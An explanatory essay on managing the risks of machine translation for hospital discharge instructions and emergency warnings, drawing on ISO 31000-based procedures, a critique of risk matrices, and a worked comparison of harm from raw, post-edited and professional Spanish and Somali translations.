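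### Weather warnings

An hour's delay is usually tolerable in a hospital, but a tornado warning can be worthless after 15 minutes. A human reviewer therefore has to check each translation extremely quickly, or the warning goes out only in English.

The US National Weather Service has used AI to translate forecasts and warnings into languages including Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. In April 2025 it paused the translations after its contract with the supplier, Lilt, lapsed, and it resumed them later that month. The pause made the service worse for families who can't read English warnings, but an error rate alone would count it as an improvement, because a service that translates nothing makes no translation errors. An agency that depends on one supplier should include the chance of an interruption in its risk assessment, along with the chance of a mistranslation.

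The main alternative to live translation is the template. Weather warnings repeat the same elements: a type of danger, a place, a time and an instruction such as "Take shelter now". Professionals can translate 40 such phrases into ten languages in advance, and a second person can check each of the 400 translations without time pressure. During the storm, software inserts only the place and the time. The instruction, where an error could kill, has already had more review than any discharge sheet.

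Templates fail when forecasters need to say something new, for example that a particular bridge has been destroyed or that people should ignore an earlier evacuation order. They are also available only in the languages somebody has prepared. A warning can combine the two methods, using a template for the instruction and machine translation for the details. If the machine translation gets a road name wrong, the reader still knows to take shelter. Checking the machine translation afterwards is too late to help during that storm, but the checked text can be used as a template for later warnings.

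Hospitals could use pre-approved translations more than they do. An instruction such as "Come back immediately if you have a fever above 38°C" is as predictable as "Take shelter now", so a translator could approve it years before a patient needs it.

### A roadmap for hospitals

The federal rule tells hospitals when to have a translation reviewed, but not how to choose the software or organize the review. In September 2025 Ivan Lopez and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford tried to supply the missing instructions in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* summarizes their plan, which has a hospital proceed in stages:

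1. Test the model on the hospital's own past documents, in a secure environment, before any patient sees its output.
2. Run a small pilot for a fixed period and record the quality and effects of the translations.
3. Begin regular use only with the kinds of document and the languages that the model handles consistently well. Routine discharge summaries in Spanish might qualify, but not surgical consent forms in Korean.
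4. Use the translations that human translators have approved to train the model further.

Testing on past documents is the most valuable stage, because published error rates vary so much by language and type of text. It also costs little, since hospitals that employ translators already have the originals and the professional translations. The last stage is risky because if a translator approves a fluent sentence with a missing "not", the hospital then trains the model on that error.

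Lopez and colleagues worry about translators who come to trust the software too much. They recommend occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a passage unchanged. This forces a second look at the sentences a tired reviewer skips, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewer misses, as planting known errors would.

They also advise doctors to write in plain language, and suggest having a language model tidy the doctor's notes before translation. This could remove the abbreviations and typing errors that caused trouble in San Francisco, but it adds a step at which a model can introduce false details, as one did when it described a patient's "stump" as having a hand. Since the doctor can read English, the obvious precaution is for the doctor to approve the tidied version before the software translates it.

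For routine monitoring, the plan combines automatic scores with occasional samples that translators mark by hand using MQM. The scores could show that an update has made the software worse overall, but they are unreliable for detecting single dangerous errors, as the Galen translations showed. Lopez and colleagues also want hospitals to track readmissions and deaths, but a single hospital is unlikely to have enough patients to detect a modest effect on either.

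Two simpler measures in the plan are the time a translation takes and the share of patients with limited English who receive discharge instructions in their own language. The second is the same measure as the 8% cited in the argument against strict review, but taken in the hospital's own wards. Lopez and colleagues do not explain how to collect it, but a hospital that records each patient's preferred language and keeps a copy of every discharge sheet could count it by hand for a week.

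## Choosing between machine and human translation by risk

A hospital that has tested its translation software still has to decide, for each kind of text, whether to send out the raw output, have a linguist correct it, order a professional translation or leave the text in English. Manufacturers face the same choice with manuals. The European standard for translation services that applied until 2015 prescribed the same process for every text, including a check by a second person. Canfora and Ottmann object that this is more than a hotel leaflet needs and may be too little for the manual of a dangerous machine, so a certificate can give clients a false sense of security. They propose applying ISO 31000, a risk management standard for any organization, to translation instead.

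### A procedure based on ISO 31000

The procedure runs in a loop of four steps:

1. **Identify.** The company lists the texts it has translated, who translates them and what a wrong translation could cause. If none of its products can injure anyone, it can cross physical danger off the list.
2. **Analyse.** For each kind of text, it judges how likely each type of damage is and how much it would matter.
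3. **Evaluate.** It combines these judgments into an overall risk of low, high or very high.
4. **Treat.** It chooses measures that bring the risk down to a tolerable level, then monitors whether they work.

The same text can carry different risks in different situations. A clumsy guest leaflet may amuse visitors to a small Turkish hotel, but it could seriously damage an expensive international chain. Only the client knows the situation, so Canfora and Ottmann insist that the client assess the risk. The translator can then advise on measures to address it.

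The analysis uses a risk matrix, a grid that sets types of damage against levels of likelihood. The company colours each risk green, yellow or red, and Canfora and Ottmann give these colours 1, 10 and 50 points. The points are invented, as are the three examples:

| Type of damage | Small hotel's guest leaflet | Assembly instructions for a halogen lamp | Manual for a computer-controlled machine tool |
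|---|---|---|---|
| Poor internal communication | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of reputation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product hard or impossible to use | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Damage to property | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Danger to life and limb | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| **Total** | **23 (low)** | **81 (high)** | **161 (very high)** |

Totals up to 50 count as low risk and totals above 100 as very high. Adding points can understate the risk. A text with a yellow risk in all five rows, including danger to life, scores 50 and counts as low. A text whose only serious risk is that it could kill someone scores 54 and counts only as high. Canfora and Ottmann prevent the second result by always rating the overall risk very high if the danger to life is red or the source text warns of such a danger. A text with a yellow danger to life and no such warning can still be rated low.

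The overall risk determines the process. For a low-risk text, only the translator checks the translation. For a high-risk text, a second translator also compares the translation with the source. At the highest risk level, the company can add a separate check of the numbers, a review by a subject expert or a test with users. On a discharge sheet, checking only the numbers would take a minute or two and could catch a dose of 5 ml that should be 0.5 ml.

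Risk managers commonly distinguish four ways to treat a risk: avoiding, accepting, sharing and reducing it. All the checks above reduce the risk. The small hotel can accept the risk of an awkward leaflet. A manufacturer can share the financial risk with an insurer or a translation agency, but this does not undo a reader's injury.

Risk avoidance is harder to apply to translation. Canfora and Ottmann remark that the only way to remove all translation risk is to stop ordering translations. That protects the client, but not a patient who cannot read English and is then given an untranslated sheet.

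### Risks that come with the software

In *Risk management and post-editing competence*, Nitzke, Hansen-Schirra and Canfora (2019) extend the procedure to machine translation. Some of the risks they list arise even when the translation is correct. Free online services often store what users paste into them, so confidential text can end up on the web, as happened to the Norwegian oil company Statoil. A discharge sheet contains a diagnosis and often a name, so a leak could harm the patient even if the translation were flawless.

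Liability is another risk. If a translation error could endanger lives, a court might decide that using machine translation was negligent and hold the client partly responsible for the damage. Nitzke and colleagues knew of no such ruling in 2019. Clients can also lose control of the process, since they may not know whether the translator they pay is using software. A hospital may then believe it has bought a professional translation when it has received lightly corrected machine output.

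The amount of post-editing should depend on the risk. Light post-editing makes the text understandable and preserves its meaning but may leave clumsy grammar, while full post-editing also corrects the language. Nitzke and colleagues suggest raw machine output or light post-editing for low-risk texts and full post-editing for high-risk ones. For very high-risk texts, the client has to consider whether full post-editing plus a further revision is safe enough. If it isn't, a human should translate from scratch. Even when it is safe enough, the extra checks may cost more than the software saves.

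They also turn these considerations into a decision tree. The first question is whether machine translation is an option at all, given the kind of text and the risks the organization will tolerate. If it is, the next questions are whether a well-trained system is available, whether there are enough good translations to train one, and whether the text is too sensitive for an outside service. Deadlines and the useful life of the text also matter. Raw output may be good enough for a customer's message that one employee reads once. In a hospital, the deadline belongs in the first question, because waiting for a translation can itself harm the patient.

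Machine translation often works best on the texts where errors are most dangerous. It works well on short, repetitive, tightly worded sentences, and technical writers word warnings this way to prevent misunderstanding. A company that automated its easiest texts first would therefore start with its warnings. Simplifying the source text may not help much. Nitzke and colleagues cite a study in which controlled language improved the output of older systems but made no difference to the quality of neural machine translation.

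### Effort where the stakes are highest

Some sentences in a text can matter more than others. In *Risk Management in Translation*, the translation scholar Anthony Pym distinguishes the stakes of a choice, meaning its estimated consequences, from its risk, which also depends on how often things go wrong. A dose has high stakes even if the software rarely gets it wrong. Pym advises putting the most effort into the high-stakes parts. A linguist with ten minutes to revise a discharge sheet should therefore start with the medicines and the reasons to return to hospital, and can leave a stilted greeting alone.

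Pym's main example is an Australian warning that a bushfire is approaching and residents can no longer leave. Many languages have both a formal and an informal "you", and machine translation often mixes them up. A translator could rewrite the sentence to avoid the problem, but the fire is moving fast. Because the wrong form is unlikely to stop anyone from understanding the message, Pym would consider accepting the mistake to save time.

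Melbourne, whose residents speak more than 270 languages at home, made the opposite choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The authorities at first used only certified translators, mainly to get the medical terms right. They put too much of their effort into terminology. The translations came too late to be useful, and they appeared in print and on websites while most people were looking for information on social media. The government later let doctors and religious leaders with no translation training pass on the messages, against its own policy.

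Sandra Halverson and Haidee Kotze object that people do not make choices by rationally weighing costs and benefits. Pym replies in the position paper *Risk management in translation* (2025) that the principle is a lesson for students and was never meant to describe how all translators think. As an exception, Pym admits that unimportant passages sometimes deserve care, because a trivial mistake can make readers lose trust in the translator. For example, a patient who finds a silly error at the top of a discharge sheet may doubt the dose given below it, even if the dose is correct.

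Pym is wary of reducing risk to numbers, because they measure only what someone chose to measure. During the pandemic, counting deaths led to different policies than counting lost years of productive life. The calculation below estimates how many patients come to harm and leaves out privacy, cost and whether patients feel respected.

### Spanish and Somali discharge sheets

Suppose that a hospital has to choose a route for its Spanish and Somali discharge instructions. The Seattle study by Martos and colleagues provides error rates for two of the routes. Dividing the number of sections with a clinically impactful error by the 34 sets of instructions gives the average number of faulty sections per sheet:

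- Spanish: 10 ÷ 34 = 0.29 for both the software and the professionals
- Somali: 136 ÷ 34 = 4.0 for the software and 19 ÷ 34 = 0.56 for the professionals

This measure distinguishes a sheet with one dangerous passage from a sheet with four, which the share of faulty sheets does not. Every other value is an assumption:

- Patients and their families fail to notice 80% of the errors.
- They act on 25% of the errors they miss.
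- 10% of those actions lead to harm that needs extra medical care.
- An English sheet alone leads to such harm in 30 of 1,000 patients.
- The harm is spread evenly over ten days after discharge.
- Raw output is ready at once, a post-edited version after 12 hours and a professional translation after three days. Until then the patient has only the English.
- A post-editor removes 75% of the clinically impactful errors.

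The first three assumptions are the middle steps of the chain from error to harm. Together they give each faulty section a 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance of harming the patient. If n is the number of faulty sections per sheet and w is the share of the ten days that passes before the translation arrives, then:

patients harmed per 1,000 = w × 30 + (1 − w) × 1,000 × n × 0.02

For a professional Somali translation, w is 0.3. The wait harms 0.3 × 30 = 9 patients, and errors in the translation harm another 0.7 × 1,000 × 0.56 × 0.02 = 7.8, or about 16.8 in all. The other routes follow in the same way:

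| Route | Spanish: harmed per 1,000 | Somali: harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | 5.9 | 80 |
| Post-edited | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| Professional | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| None (English only) | 30 | 30 |

In Spanish, post-editing is safest and the professional translation is worse than raw output, entirely because of the three-day wait. If both arrived at the same time, they would do equal harm. In Somali, the professional translation is safest despite the wait, and raw output harms more than twice as many patients as the English sheet.

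Since most of the inputs are guesses, it is more useful to know how far each would have to change to reverse a result:

| Comparison | Safer with these assumptions | The result reverses if |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish: raw or English only | Raw | English sheets harm fewer than 6 patients in 1,000, instead of 30 |
| Spanish: post-edited or raw | Post-edited | Post-editing takes longer than about a day and a half, instead of 12 hours |
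| Somali: raw or English only | English only | Fewer than 34% of the raw sections have an impactful error, instead of 92% |
| Somali: professional or post-edited | Professional | The post-editor removes more than 80% of the errors, instead of 75% |

The first and third results would hold even if the assumptions were far off, but the last is sensitive to them. Brewster and colleagues found that post-edited Somali translations scored about the same as professional ones for risk of harm. To match that on the Seattle texts, a post-editor would have to remove 86% of the software's errors. Post-editing would then harm about 12 patients in 1,000, fewer than the delayed professional translation. But Brewster and colleagues started from GPT-4o's output on different texts, so their result may not apply here. A hospital deciding how to handle Somali translations should measure what share of errors its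 post-editors catch before refining any other estimate.

The comparison also depends on whether we count faulty sections or faulty sheets. The professionals produced four faulty Spanish sheets and the software eight, a difference that could be due to chance. By that count, a professional translation is safer than raw machine output as long as it arrives within about 20 hours.

Somali patients would probably notice such bad translations more often than the 20% assumed here. But a patient who recognizes a sentence as nonsense still doesn't know what to do, and is in roughly the same position as someone with an English sheet. Since 92% of the raw Somali sections contained an impactful error, a patient who spotted every one would have very little usable advice left.

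The 92% rate for Somali is for Azure's translator, so a newer system could produce a different result. Jessica Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small test of other tools. The hospital's translators translated phrases that Google Translate and ChatGPT had produced, without seeing the English originals. They found nonsense and invented words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. These findings are a reason to test a new model in Somali before trusting it, though they are little evidence of how often such errors occur.

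### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Many organizations would replace these probabilities with scores, rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. But the scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance, so an event rated 4 for likelihood need not be twice as likely as one rated 2. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, finds that a British aviation regulator's guidance on safety management makes the mistake of treating such scores as measured quantities. By the numbers in the guidance's sample matrix, a "remote" but "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" but "major" one, which nothing in the definitions supports.

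Multiplying likelihood and severity levels can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. Level 1 likelihood means one sheet in 100,000, and level 1 severity counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Error | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected harm per sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 5 (10,000 units) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.1 |
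| Wrong clinic phone number | 3 (1 in 1,000) | 2 (10 units) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.01 |

The phone number gets the higher score, although its expected harm is a tenth of the overdose's. Adding the levels would rank them correctly, with 6 for the overdose and 5 for the phone number, because each level stands for a tenfold step and so the levels work like logarithms. If the steps are uneven or nobody has defined them, adding isn't reliable either.

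Wolters Kluwer also describes how very different risks can fall into the same box of a matrix, which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called "range compression" in a 2008 critique. If the top level of likelihood means "more than 10% of sheets", a matrix would give the same likelihood rating to the professional Spanish translations in Seattle, where 12% of sheets had a clinically impactful error, and the raw Somali ones, where 97% did.

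Matrices do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in the comparison of the overdose and the phone number. In theory, their ratings can then be worse than random choices. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested this with real data on infections from blood transfusions. They confirmed the problem but found its practical extent limited in that case, so they would keep the matrix as an aid to discussion. Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and would replace matrices entirely with fully quantitative methods.

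One objection to Krisper is that most of the quantities are unknown in translation, and invented probabilities, like those behind the Spanish and Somali figures above, can look more exact than they are. But a nurse can dispute the assumption that patients act on a quarter of the errors they miss, and anyone can recalculate the result with a different value. A severity of "3" is harder to dispute because nobody knows exactly what it means. A coloured matrix is good enough for separating hotel leaflets from machine manuals, but too coarse for choosing between post-editing and a professional translation, where a difference of five percentage points can change the result.

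### Conditions for sending out raw output

Expected harm is an average, so two translation routes can have the same expected harm even if only one of them causes deaths. For example, a delay in care might count as 1 unit of harm and a death as 100. One route delays care for 6 patients in 1,000. Another delays care for 1 in 1,000 and leads to the death of 1 in 20,000. Both come to 6 units per 1,000 patients, but a hospital that sends out 5,000 sheets a year can expect the second route to cause a death every four years.

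Software can also repeat the same mistake. A translator who misreads "hold the kidney medicine" once gets one sheet wrong, but a system that misreads it may get every sheet containing the phrase wrong until somebody notices. Two translation methods with the same average error rate can therefore produce very different numbers of errors in their worst weeks.

A hard stop is a rule that applies however well the software scores on average. A hospital could use one to forbid unreviewed machine translation of doses, instructions to start or stop a medicine, and consent forms. For US hospitals, the federal rule on review already amounts to a hard stop for these texts. Software can enforce part of a hard stop by holding back any sheet in which the numbers in the source and the translation differ.

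Hard stops must cover more than medicines. In the 2019 test of Google Translate, sentences about medication made up 13% of the text and contained a third of the potentially harmful errors in Spanish and about a quarter in Chinese. A rule limited to medication would miss the rest, including mistranslated reasons to return to hospital.

A system also needs to pass a test in each language before patients see its output. Brewster and colleagues would consider fully automatic translation for tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages that meet strict standards. Those standards should require more than being better than English only, because under the assumptions above, a system could meet that requirement with an impactful error in every third section.

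Testing matters most for languages that machines translate poorly, but Nigatu and colleagues note that human translators for those languages are scarce, so a hospital may have nobody to judge its Somali output. Martos and colleagues suggest that institutions share their professionally translated documents and pay the translators who produced them. Several hospitals could also share one Somali test instead of each running a smaller one.

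Test results for machine translation go out of date. In 2019, Google Translate got 81% of Chinese sentences right, but in the later comparison by Kong and colleagues both tools reached at least 90%. Results also apply only to the tool tested, since Wu and colleagues found harmful errors in the output of some tools but not others. Quality can fall even if the software stays the same. Martos and colleagues warn of "dataset shift", in which a hospital's texts come to differ from those the system was trained on, as might happen when the hospital opens a new clinic with its own vocabulary.

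The hospital therefore has to repeat the test after every update and at regular intervals. If an update doubled the Spanish error rate from 7% to 14% of sections, a retest on 148 sections would find about 21 faulty ones instead of 10, enough to justify switching the system off while someone investigates. To detect rarer failures, such as a newly mistranslated "hold", the hospital should keep a fixed list of sentences that would be dangerous if mistranslated and check all of them at every retest. Testing after every update requires a supplier that announces its updates, which is another reason to avoid free online services.

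Between tests, the hospital depends on reports of errors and near misses. The log is much more useful if it records the language and software version of every sheet. When a nurse discovers that the software translated "hold" as "keep taking", staff can then find and phone every other patient who received the same sentence.

The hospital may still not choose the safest route, because it keeps the savings while the patients bear the harm. Suppose a professional Somali translation costs $50 more than raw machine output. Using the software for 1,000 patients would save the hospital $50,000, but about 63 more patients would come to harm, a saving of roughly $800 for each. Canfora and Ottmann's points might not prevent this choice, because they mainly measure the risk to the company.

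Patients should have a say in setting the limits. Martos and colleagues caution against assuming we know how families weigh quality against speed. Some may prefer a rough translation the same day to a good one days later, at least if they know it is rough. The hospital has to tell them how it produced the translation and what kinds of errors to expect.

Taira and colleagues report that the 2019 test's team recommended providing machine translations alongside the English instructions, never in place of them, with a warning that the translation may contain errors. A pharmacist or a relative who reads English can then check a doubtful sentence. A phone number for an interpreter would help patients who have nobody to ask. If these measures raised the share of errors that patients notice from 20% to 40%, and an interpreter then explained the correct instruction, raw Spanish output would harm 4.4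 patients in 1,000 instead of 5.9. Raw Somali output would still harm 60 in 1,000, twice as many as the English sheet alone.
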